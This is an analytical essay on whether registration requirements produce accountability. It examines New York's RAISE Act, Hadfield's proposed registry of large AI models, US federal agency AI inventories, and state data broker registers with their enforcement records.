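# Registration Requirements for AI Developers and Whether They Produce Accountability

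## What registration is and how to judge whether it works

A registration requirement is a legal duty to give a public authority specified facts about oneself or an activity. Registering does not require meeting a standard or waiting for approval. Governments keep registers of such things as companies, lobbyists and clinical trials, and in the 2020s several extended the practice to AI developers. Supporters expect registration to make developers easier to hold to account, but a register can exist without changing what the developers on it do.

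New York State will soon require large AI developers to register under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which contains the text of the requirement, bars these developers from building or running their most powerful models in the state without a current filing that names the company, its main owners and its contact people. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Some legislators already want to go beyond registration with a bill from late October that would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices and let a state office limit the computing power developers use, according to StateScoop's *New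 York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines them differently. A model learns from data in a long computation called a training run, and engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of its arithmetic steps. Developers can estimate that count before training starts, which makes it convenient for legislators. A compute threshold is a FLOP figure above which a legal duty applies. New York's threshold is 10^26 operations, according to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about four months to do that many.

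### Registration and its neighbours

In the simplest form of registration, a person gives an authority identifying information without having to pass an inspection first. The owner of a hobby drone in the United States, for example, gives the aviation authority a name and address and gets a number to put on the drone. Notification is registration triggered by an event, as when a doctor who diagnoses measles must report the case to the public health office. In AI law, the event may be a model crossing a compute threshold.

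Public disclosure gives the facts to everyone instead of to an office, as a nutrition label does. Auditing brings in an examiner, such as an accountant who checks a company's books and reports whether they are right. Licensing bans an activity until an authority permits it. For example, nobody may drive alone on a public road until they have passed a driving test and received a licence, which the authority can refuse or later take away.

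One reason registration is confused with licensing is that registration rules often contain a ban too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article mostly by Stanford researchers, notes that a firm generally has to register before it starts the regulated activity, such as selling securities. The firm can lift this ban itself by filing, whereas only the authority can lift a ban under a licensing rule, after a review that may end in a refusal.

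Official names are a poor guide to which of these types a government has set up. A pesticide in the United States needs "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the product's costs and benefits in detail before approving it, so the registration is in substance a licence. Guha and colleagues also describe a disclosure duty so expensive to meet that it works as a ban on smaller companies. New York's statute calls its filing a "disclosure statement", although the developer submits it to a state office. Some regimes mix the types. Every maker of medical devices that sells in the United States must register and list its products, and riskier devices may also need approval before sale.

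A registration requirement can also become de facto licensing with no change to its wording, if officials can hold up a filing or informally stop a firm they have doubts about. The regime is still registration if a firm can go ahead even when the authority dislikes what it has filed.

### What accountability requires

"Accountability" is harder to define. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office,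 or sometimes a single superior or a journalist.

The actor first informs the forum, the two then debate whether the information is adequate and the conduct acceptable, and finally the forum judges. Bovens says transparency alone is not accountability, because a body can publish everything it does without any particular forum examining it. Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that sanctions must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. Sanctions can include a ruined reputation, not just fines, and a different body can impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a fault and parliament forces the remedy.

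Bovens wrote about officials and public bodies in the European Union, but the definition also fits a company that answers to a regulator quite well. Following the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, Bovens traces the idea of accountability to a register, the Domesday Books. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to declare what they possessed, and royal agents listed it all. Account-giving was a separate step that came later, and by the early twelfth century the crown ruled through central audits and accounts that its subjects gave twice a year.

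Similarly, an AI register filing that gives a company's name, address and owners identifies the actor to the forum but does not explain the actor's conduct. It can ease what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people in a large organisation contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell whom to question. The register helps by giving the authority a legal entity and a person to contact.

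### Five tests

Five tests of a register follow from this definition: coverage, compliance, accuracy, use and consequence.

Coverage is whether the legal definition includes the actors that matter. A firm outside the definition has no forum to answer to under that law. Definitions can be too wide or too narrow. When New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems, officials feared that the rules "would apply to every calculator and Excel document", and a register that broad would overwhelm its staff with filings. Compute thresholds are more likely to be too narrow. Guha and colleagues treat FLOP as a loose proxy for what a model can do, because better methods let small models do what once took large ones, and because developers can improve a model after the main training run through further training on specialised data, better prompts or connections to other software.

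Firms also design products to fall below thresholds. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, the chipmaker Nvidia designed slower ones that fell under the limit. Whether that counts as evasion depends on the rule's purpose, since a rule meant to keep the fastest chips out of China has partly worked if only slower ones arrive.

Compliance is whether those required to register do so. Commercial secrecy can stop them, but so can difficulty with definitions and paperwork, even at public agencies with no profits to protect. The US government ordered its agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use, but Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first declined to classify its facial scanning of travellers as AI.

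A register can be full of errors even if every firm files on time, so accuracy needs its own test. US regulators, for example, gave up random sampling of food products, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. An official can quickly check a company's address, but the size of a training run or the result of a safety test is harder to check. Guha and colleagues expect that only an in-depth audit could verify some developers' claims, and regulators may lack the legal power or the staff to carry one out.

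Use means that somebody reads the filings, asks questions about them and reaches a judgement. Guha and colleagues argue that the benefit of a register is clearest when it feeds a decision the government has to make. Handling incident reports is one example. If two hospitals report a fault in an AI system, the regulator can use the names in a register to work out whether they mean the same system and which company to call. This work requires staff. New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the registration deadline (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

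Consequence is what happens to the firm. Nearly every registration law sets a penalty for failing to file or for filing falsely. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a consequence for the conduct that the filing reveals. A regime can seem strict because it imposes heavy fines for late paperwork, yet have no power over dangerous behaviour.

There is some evidence that registration changes conduct. Guha and colleagues cite research in which hedge funds misreported less after a registration requirement took effect. But registering with the US securities regulator also exposes a fund's managers to inspection, which may account for much of the effect. The finding may therefore not apply to an AI developer that registers and never hears from the authority again.

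### Two compliance rates

Claims about compliance need particular care because a compliance rate can mean either the share of registered firms that file correctly or the share of all firms required to register that do so. Suppose a law requires 100 firms to register, 60 do, and 57 of those file correctly. The authority can truthfully report 95 per cent compliance among registrants, but only 57 per cent of the firms required to register have complied.

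An official can calculate the 95 per cent rate among registrants from the register alone. Calculating the overall rate of 57 per cent also requires knowing that there are 100 firms in total, and that number has to come from another source, such as tax records, a trade directory or a researcher's own search. Where no one has done this work, the overall rate is unknown. A high rate among registrants is no substitute for it, because the firms that came forward are probably the more careful ones.

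Neither rate measures coverage. If the legal definition had missed another 20 firms in the same business, both percentages would be the same, but the authority would have correct filings from fewer than half of the 120 relevant firms.

### When a firm registers

Why would the other 40 firms stay away? Some will not have heard of the law. For those that have, the standard economic account of deterrence gives a simple condition. Let *p* be the chance that the authority catches an unregistered firm and penalises it, *F* the size of the penalty, and *S* what the firm saves by staying off the list. A firm that cares only about money registers when

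*p* × *F* > *S*.

New York's penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year. If a firm would save a hypothetical $50,000 that year by staying off the list, registering is the cheaper choice once the chance of a penalty exceeds about 14 per cent. If it would save a hypothetical $1 million, staying off the list is cheaper even if the firm is certain to be fined the full $365,000.

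*S* includes the filing fee, staff time, any further reports that registered firms may owe, and the awkward questions that an active regulator will ask. The tests are therefore in tension, because the more an authority uses its register, the more a firm gains by staying off it, and the penalty has to rise to match.

If violations are detected but never punished, *p* stays at zero. Guha and colleagues point to the US rules on reporting clinical trial results. One study found that almost 55 per cent of the trials in its sample violated them, even though late reports could incur penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Outside researchers could identify the offenders, but officials had shied away from punishing them, so the expected penalty was very small.

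For frontier developers, the likely weak point is inaccurate filing rather than failure to register. There are few of them, most are well known, and a company that trains models of that size can hardly hide, so an authority would soon notice if one were missing from the register. A false or incomplete statement in a filing is much harder to spot. The probability of detection, *p*, may therefore be close to one for failing to register and close to zero for registering inaccurately.

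The condition also covers only the firm and the authority. It omits gatekeepers, third parties such as buyers or scientific journals that refuse to deal with anyone unregistered. If hospitals bought AI systems only from registered developers, a developer that sold to hospitals would lose money by not registering. *S* would then be negative, and the developer would register even if the authority never fined anyone.

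## The proposal for a national registry of large AI models

A law can also enforce registration through the people who sell and use models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that governments keep a register of the largest AI models and make it illegal to sell or use a model of that size unless it is registered. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, restates the proposal and describes its enforcement in more detail.

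### Why a government would want one

Hadfield takes the word "legibility" from James Scott, a scholar of the modern state, who used it to mean a state's ability to identify the people and property it governs. Rulers who wanted to tax land had to map the plots and record who owed tax on each. They imposed fixed surnames for similar reasons, as in China from the fourth century BCE. Hadfield sees company and vehicle registers as later versions of the same tool.

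By her account, governments had enough visibility into AI until late 2022, because it came inside the products and decisions of businesses they already knew, such as a bank's credit scoring. A large language model, however, has almost unlimited uses, nobody can reliably predict its abilities from its design, and companies keep much of what they know about it secret. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but it cannot afford to build its own copy of a frontier model. Testing the model through the company's public service gives an incomplete picture, since the company may filter the answers or change the model after the test.

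Governments judge the dangers of AI largely from what companies choose to tell them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on machine learning, but Hinton and Bengio think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while LeCun finds the idea ridiculous. Hadfield asks whom governments should believe. Registration would give officials some evidence of their own about the dangers.

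Her slogan, "you can't regulate what you can't see", is too strong if taken literally. Laws on biological weapons apply to people who use AI whether or not officials know the model exists. The slogan is more accurate for rules about the models themselves, such as a compulsory safety test, because officials who do not know about a model cannot check whether its developer ran the test.

### What developers would file

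In Hadfield's version, a developer would report the computing power and amount of data used to train the model, its number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), its data sources, the tests the developer has run, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to hand over the model itself. It would not have to meet any standard either, so a developer that had run no safety tests could register by saying so. Hadfield hopes that the duty to report will make companies keep better track of what they are building. But because companies would report only what they know, the duty also gives them a small incentive not to investigate their models' capabilities and risks.

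Hadfield and colleagues put the threshold slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Hadfield explains that they meant it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, whether or not danger begins there, and that they expected the threshold to move.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the details, with Hadfield as one of the four writers. They would also collect the developer's legal identity and contacts, the hardware it used, its security measures, its plans for monitoring the model after release, and whether outsiders can download the model. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

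- at least 10^26 FLOP in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (tokens are words or pieces of words);
- at least 10^12 parameters active when the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or if it has shown that it can help people in such a field.

Ten thousand chips that need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^23 in under three hours. McKernon and colleagues chose the thresholds to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation. New York's law still uses 10^26, so its threshold has not kept up with frontier models.

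Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, but not before training it. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model could do harm earlier, for example if someone stole it or its developer lost control of it during a test. They accept this risk because earlier filings would be less accurate and companies abandon many experimental models. A model that a company used only internally would never appear in the registry.

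A developer could file similar models as a family, and would have to file again in full only if a version exceeded the family's previous maximum by, for example, 20 per cent in size, compute or data, or came out some years later. Read literally, this rule would let a company double its compute over four versions without a new filing, by raising it 19 per cent each time. A separate duty to check and correct every entry twice a year would reduce this problem. McKernon and colleagues think quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department was then proposing, would burden companies for little extra safety information, while yearly updates would leave the register out of date.

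### Who could read the filings

Only the government would see the registry's contents. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials see commercial details that competitors do not, and she leaves public transparency to other laws. McKernon and colleagues add that some of the information is dangerous, since the results of a test for weapons knowledge might show a criminal how to extract it from the model, and a data centre's location might help a saboteur. They would let the public check only whether a developer had registered a particular model.

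Confidentiality would limit outside scrutiny of the registry. Because the US register of clinical trials is public, outside researchers could identify the trials that broke the reporting rules. With a confidential AI registry, an outsider could notice that a well-known model was missing but could not tell whether a filing was false. The agency would be the only forum, in Bovens's terms, and nobody else could read the filings if its staff did not.

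### Buyers and the off-switch

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, just as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Hadfield would penalise buyers who failed to check. The threat of losing customers would also put pressure on developers abroad, whom a fine might not reach. McKernon and colleagues would enforce the rule against businesses, such as phone makers and software firms, rather than try to prosecute every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot.

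The proposal would also fine developers a share of their annual turnover. It does not set the share, but it cites the European Union's data protection law, which allows up to 4 per cent. At that rate, a company with sales of $10 billion could be fined $400 million, over a thousand times what New York can charge for a year's failure to register.

The government could stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration, because buyers would keep checking the model's status. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". In her hypothetical example, one developer discloses a dangerous ability that other developers have not yet tested for, and officials suspend models while they investigate. The switch might require software that checks the register each time a customer's program sends a request to the model. It would work less well for a model that people can download, because the government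 would have to rely on each business to stop using its own copy.

The off-switch brings the proposal close to licensing. Developers would not have to wait for permission, but officials could later suspend a model, and Hadfield does not say what degree of risk would justify this. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing requirements for now and say the register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing among the things it would make possible. Developers would also have to consider that describing a model's dangers candidly might get it suspended.

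### Objections and replies

Cuéllar also joined Guha and colleagues in writing the fullest criticism of the idea. They accept that registration can fill gaps in what regulators know about an industry. But because registers are costly to run, they want regulators to first show that missing information is preventing useful regulation.

The objection that compute tracks risk poorly weakens Hadfield's proposal less than it would weaken a register of dangerous models. Toner and Fist, who helped run a series of workshops on frontier AI in 2023, say "frontier" can mean either models that go beyond anything yet built or models above some level of danger. Like Hadfield, they favour the definition by novelty. Compute is a fairly good measure for that purpose because it correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type, officials can verify it, and only rich companies can afford much of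 it.

Toner and Fist still doubt that compute alone can determine which models should be registered. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers respond by splitting large payments into smaller ones. A developer facing strict rules might find equally creative ways to count its compute. The register would also omit a small model that turned out to have a dangerous ability. Hadfield says a government could then extend the law. But the government would first have to learn about the model from some other source, and she wanted registration to remove that difficulty.

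Replacing compute with tests of ability would create other problems. Guha and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, and that a model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. A developer could also adjust a model so that it failed the test but kept the ability being tested.

The number of filings would depend on the threshold. When Guha and colleagues wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 120,000 models. If even a small proportion of them had to register, the staff might miss errors and the filings that mattered most. Hadfield's threshold would exclude nearly all of these models. But if small models keep improving, a government will be tempted to lower the threshold. The register would then also burden the academic and open-source developers whose published work has taught outsiders much of what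 they know about large models, and officials could end up knowing less about them.

Hadfield could answer that, even without an audit, an office with filings from every frontier developer could check their claims by comparing them. If one company reported no sign of an ability that its rivals had found in similar models, officials could ask why. This would catch some careless filings, but officials without the power to inspect would have to accept the company's reply. Comparison would not help if all the companies had missed the same danger.

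Guha and colleagues argue that registration helps most when it informs a government decision, and this objection is harder to answer. Hadfield argues that nobody yet knows which decisions governments will face, and that a registry would train the officials who will have to make them. She calls the registry a "seed crystal" for future regulators. This is a good argument for a registry only if the government also hires experts to read the filings.

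### The US government's inventory of its own AI

Guha and colleagues support their doubts with the inventories in which US agencies list their own uses of AI. An executive order at the end of Donald Trump's first term required these inventories, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Agencies once left out a great deal, but more of them now report. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 21 agencies reported uses in 2023, none of them small, and 41 reported uses in the 2025 inventory, including 11 small ones.

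That inventory, which the White House budget office published in 2026, lists 3,611 uses but leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Even its rate of growth is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the previous year's total at 1,757, which implies an increase of 105 per cent. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts it at about 2,133, which implies an increase of 69 per cent.

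Some of the increase came from changes in reporting, not new AI. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The agency had begun to include research projects. If she is right, NASA's earlier list contained roughly 4 per cent of what it now counts. FedScoop also found that many entries had no category and that some agencies had not kept the identification numbers that let readers follow a system from year to year.

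Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are "high-impact" and so need extra safeguards. In 110 cases, they ruled that a use the rules presume to be high-impact was not, often because they judged that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called that test "extremely narrow". FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that an inspector general told the Small Business Administration in September to classify its high-impact uses better.

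The Department of Homeland Security has had the most trouble. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that the department did not verify the entries in its AI inventory, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not AI at all. Its immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, in May 2025, but FedScoop reported that the app did not appear in the inventory until January 2026. McKernon and colleagues expected yearly updates to cause delays like this one. FedScoop (2026) also reported that the department posted a revised inventory months after its 3 April deadline.

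Reviewers disagree about whether DHS now complies. The GAO found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), though the entries give little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the administration's minimal standards. The completeness of the whole inventory remains unknown.

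Hadfield could fairly object that the agencies' lists are a poor model for her registry. Agencies list thousands of loosely defined uses, whereas she would register a few models above a numerical threshold. Agencies also don't lose customers when their lists have gaps, as unregistered companies could. Her registry would probably have better coverage and compliance. But it may not be more accurate, because companies would judge their own models' risks, much as agencies decide whether their own systems are high-impact.

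### Claims that other registers can test

Hadfield and colleagues predict that responsible companies will register because the requirement is light, and that those that don't will attract scrutiny. This works only if someone looks for companies that haven't registered. Data brokers, which trade in personal information and have reasons to avoid attention, are a harder test of the prediction than well-known AI companies.

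Medical journals that reject unregistered trials are a precedent for the claim that buyers can enforce registration. If Hadfield is right about the seed crystal, officials who receive AI filings in China or the European Union should ask companies better questions and write better rules over time. If registration can stay separate from licensing, there should be officials somewhere who have received AI filings for years, disliked some of them, and still let the products go on sale.

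## Data broker registries in US states

A data broker is a business that collects and sells personal information about people who are not its customers. SalesIntel Research, a broker in Virginia, offers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy, 2026). Most people in such a database have never dealt with the broker, and they cannot ask it to delete their details until they learn that it exists. Whether such firms register is a test of Hadfield's prediction.

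Registers have at least made the industry easier to find. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group, had identified 180 possible brokers by 2018, after more than a decade of doing research and collecting complaints and press reports. Vermont's register listed 238 a year later, and by July 2021 Vermont and California together listed 540 different firms, according to the group's *Registered Data Brokers in the United States* (2022). People-search sites, which anyone can find by searching for a name online, fell from 56 per cent of Vermont's list in 2019 to 21 per cent of the combined list in 2021. About half of the firms listed in 2021 sold marketing data, a trade that consumers rarely see.

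### What the states require

Vermont passed the first data broker registration law in 2018, in response to the data breach at the credit agency Equifax. California followed in 2019, and Texas and Oregon in 2023. Vermont's original law required brokers to file their names and addresses, what they knew about their own security breaches, and any way for people to opt out of their data collection. Brokers that offered no opt-out could still register. California at first required only a name and addresses, and let brokers add other information if they chose.

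| State | Annual fee | Fine for not registering | Limit on the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $6,000 | $200 a day | None |
| Texas | $300 | At least $100 a day | $10,000 in 12 months |
| Oregon | $600 | Up to $500 a day | $10,000 a year |
| Vermont, in 2026 | $100 | $50 a day | $10,000 a year |
| Vermont, from January 2027 | $900 | $200 a day | None |

California's registration fee, which Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker and Data Collector Registration Law* (2026) compares with those of other states, was $400 in 2021. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Data Broker Act*, brokers owe unpaid registration fees in addition to a daily fine. Texas limits the total fine, so a broker that stays unregistered for a year reaches the limit after 100 days at the minimum rate and is fined nothing more for the remaining 265 days.

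Vermont's legislature removed its limit in 2026. The other changes include a $25,000 penalty for a materially incorrect filing and a $20,000 bond that every broker must keep to cover its liabilities, according to *H.211 (Act 138)*, a fiscal note for the legislature (Moore, 2026). The new rules start in January 2027, according to *Vermont and New Jersey Data Broker Laws* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

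### Brokers missing from the lists

In April 2025 Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, combined the registers of all four states and found 750 brokers that had registered in at least one state. California's register lacked 291 of them, Vermont's 309, Oregon's 475 and Texas's 524. The missing share ranged from 39 per cent in California to 70 per cent in Texas. The two groups sent the names to the state authorities and asked them to investigate.

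A company missing from a state's registry has not necessarily broken the law, and EFF did not claim that it had. CyberScoop's *Many data brokers aren’t registering across state lines, privacy groups say* compares the four states' legal definitions, which differ. Texas covers only businesses that get most of their revenue from personal data they did not collect directly from the individual. A software company that earned a tenth of its income by selling strangers' data could therefore be a broker in California but not in Texas. A broker that handles only Texans' data need not register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 and then left the business need not register in 2025. The comparison also contained at least one error, since EFF later found that InfoPay, a company on the list it had sent to Vermont, had registered there that January. A chart caption in Privacy Rights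 Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* calls the shortfalls "significant compliance gaps", which goes further than the evidence.

All of this inflates the published counts of violators. But the method also misses any broker that has registered in none of the four states, and those are the firms regulators would most like to find. The true number for California could therefore be higher or lower than 291.

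The overlap between two registers gives a rough idea of how many firms are on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and checking what share of the next is marked. In July 2021, 135 of the 243 firms on Vermont's register were also on California's, or 56 per cent. If California had registered 56 per cent of all brokers, its 432 firms would imply about 780 in total, 240 more than the two registers listed together. The estimate is uncertain because careful firms probably register in both states, which makes it too low, while some firms on Vermont's register had no duty to register in California, which makes it too high.

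### Registered brokers that did not answer

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business what personal information it holds about them, and the business must reply within 45 days unless it gives notice that it needs more time. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) tested whether registered brokers comply. One team member, at the University of California, Irvine, tried to send a request to every broker on the state's 2024 register.

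The register had 543 entries, but 50 were duplicates. Another 28 brokers were unreachable because their website was down, their email bounced, they gave no contact details, or nobody picked up the phone. After a few more exclusions, the researcher sent requests to 454 brokers. Of these, 195 (43 per cent) never gave an answer, though 69 of the 195 had confirmed that the request arrived. The share rises to 46 per cent if the 28 unreachable brokers are included. Only about half of the 454 replied on time.

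Some of the failure to respond looks more like neglect than defiance. Brokers with an online form answered 71.5 per cent of the time, against 42.4 per cent for those that took requests by email, and unread inboxes would explain much of the difference. Neglect is still not a legal excuse. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of registered data brokers ignore user requests around personal data*, the privacy scholar Justin Sherman said that a broker must either meet a request or give a reason for refusing it. The regulator did not answer CyberScoop's questions about the study.

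Making requests also carried risks. Six brokers demanded the researcher's full Social Security number, and four of them never replied. One broker that did reply sent the researcher seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number.

Most of the brokers that answered said they held no data on the researcher. Only 22 supplied any information, and five of those seem to have returned details from the request. The researcher had no way to check the other answers. One broker that never replied had listed the researcher's exact address as an option in its identity quiz, so it clearly held some data.

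Every broker in the study had registered as required, but nearly half then failed to meet a duty they owed to the public. The study included no unregistered brokers, so it cannot show whether registration improves a firm's behaviour. However, van Kempen and colleagues list an earlier study of smartphone apps under the same Californian law, in which 81 per cent of companies responded. App companies have no comparable register, but their users can leave, which may be a stronger incentive than being listed on a government website.

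Regulating brokers' conduct seems to have done more than registering them. In 2019, about 39 per cent of brokers on Vermont's register gave people a form or an email address for opting out. California began requiring an opt-out in 2020, and by July 2021, 83 per cent of the brokers on the two states' registers offered one to Californians. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse credits the California law with at least part of the increase. The group could measure the change because the registers listed the firms to check.

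### One request to every broker

Sherman has argued that focusing regulation mainly on transparency is one of the "data broker lobbying strategies to keep the burden on consumers". In the Irvine study, sending requests to 454 brokers took almost ten hours, and the researcher would have had to repeat the process to get the data deleted.

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, uses the register to shift the work of getting data deleted from residents to brokers. It put CalPrivacy in charge of the register and ordered it to build a system that lets residents tell every registered broker to delete their data with a single request. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened to the public in January 2026, and residents can sign up in less than ten minutes. Brokers had to start acting on requests on 1 August.

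A user first proves California residency through a separate state system. They then enter identifiers such as a name, an email address and a phone number, and DROP hashes each one, turning it into a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the codes, hashes its own records in the same way and compares the two. If the codes match, the broker must delete the record unless an exemption applies, for instance because the information came from public records. It then reports to DROP what it did. The broker must also delete any data it later acquires about that person.

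CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 sign-ups by June, when the register held 581 brokers, the most since it began in 2020. By early October, over 550,000 people had signed up and the register held over 650 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). About 99 per cent of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 per cent by 100 or more. If those shares hold for everyone who had signed up, brokers had reported at least 38 million deletions in about two months.

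If 100 or more brokers typically hold data on a Californian, as that result suggests, it is odd that only 22 of 454 supplied any to the Irvine researcher. The researcher may be an unusual case, and DROP also accepts identifiers such as a phone's advertising number, which help brokers find records that a name and email address would miss. Still, many of the brokers that claimed to hold nothing in 2024 and 2025 may not have searched thoroughly.

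The deletion figures also rest on the brokers' own reports. Van Kempen and colleagues did not test deletion requests because a broker could claim to have deleted a record without proving it, and DROP users face the same problem. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* notes that brokers must undergo audits every three years from 2028 and give the reports to the regulator on request. Until then, a false report of deletion will be hard to detect.

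### False filings

California has also expanded the annual filing. A broker must now state whether it collected sensitive data, such as precise location or immigration status, and whether in the past year it sold data to or shared data with the federal government, law enforcement, certain foreign states or developers of generative AI. It must also report how many privacy requests it received.

In September 2026 CalPrivacy warned that some brokers were giving wrong answers in their registrations. Its *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) explains that the $200 daily fine applies for as long as a wrong answer stays on the register, whether the broker lied or made a mistake. The agency says it has already brought several cases over reporting errors. In one of its examples, a broker sells location data to a start-up that is building a chatbot, and the law relies on the broker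 to judge whether this client counts as an AI developer.

The agency invites the public to report errors, but people can rarely know who a broker's clients are. Their reports are much more likely to reveal an outdated web address than a concealed sale to a foreign government.

### Fines for not registering

Deletion requests made through DROP never reach unregistered brokers, because those brokers don't download them. EFF warned of this problem in 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers' Failure to Register* (2026) reports that California launched a sweep for unregistered brokers in October 2024, created a dedicated "strike force" in November 2025, and had brought nine cases by January 2026. By September the total had passed a dozen.

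The California Privacy Protection Agency usually bases its fines on the number of days a broker went unregistered. It fined S&P Global, the financial data company, $62,600 for going 313 days without registering in 2025, or $200 per day, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency takes action against two data brokers* (2026). It fined National Public Data, a Florida broker that registered only after investigators contacted it, $46,000 for 230 days, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Florida Data Broker Fined $46,000 by California Privacy Watchdog* (2025). The agency later fined Cybba $52,400, according to Paul Weiss, and SalesIntel $36,400.

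These fines punish companies for failing to register, not for how they treat people's data. The amount was trivial for S&P Global, and the lapse may not have been deliberate. Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown* attributes it to an administrative error, and a company of that size would be unlikely to risk an investigation to save a fee of a few thousand dollars.

Yet some registration cases led the regulator to misconduct beyond the failure to register. It fined Datamasters, a small firm that sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions, $45,000 for not registering, and also ordered it to delete all its data on Californians and stop selling the lists. Another broker, Background Alert, had advertised that it could find "scary" amounts of information about people, and had to shut down or pay a large fine. LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, had required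 people to give part of their Social Security number before they could opt out. The regulator used the registration law and the privacy law together for the first time in its case against LocateSmarter, and the penalty was $116,490 (CalPrivacy, 2026).

These cases come closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the regulator examined what the company did with data and made it change its practices. Only the LocateSmarter case used the privacy law. The Datamasters decision rested on the Delete Act alone, and the company agreed to its terms in a settlement, so a regulator can use even a missing registration to influence how a company handles data. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, not other brokers that sell similar lists.

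### Does it pay to register?

California's figures show how far a fine can push a firm that cares only about money, which will register when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size exceeds the saving from staying off the list. A broker that stays off for a year risks a fine of $73,000 (365 × $200) and must still pay the $6,000 fee if caught, for a total of $79,000. If the fee is all it saves, registering is the cheaper choice once

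*p* > 6,000 ÷ 79,000 ≈ 7.6 per cent,

or roughly one chance in thirteen. Staying away for two years doubles both amounts, so the break-even point does not change.

Whether the chance of a penalty is high enough to deter a calculating firm depends on the total number of brokers, which nobody has counted. Suppose that the regulator brought 13 cases in the two years after the sweep began. If all 291 brokers missing from California's list in 2025 had a duty to register, and no others did, the chance was about 4.5 per cent, which is too low. If only 150 of them had that duty, it was 8.7 per cent, just high enough. Adding 200 brokers that had never registered anywhere to those 150 lowers it to between 3 and 4 per cent.

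The risk of a fine also varies by firm. California's investigators can compare their register with Vermont's to find brokers that registered only in Vermont, but a broker on no list is far harder to find. Registering honestly in one state therefore raises the risk of a fine in the others, which gives a firm that wants to hide a reason to register nowhere.

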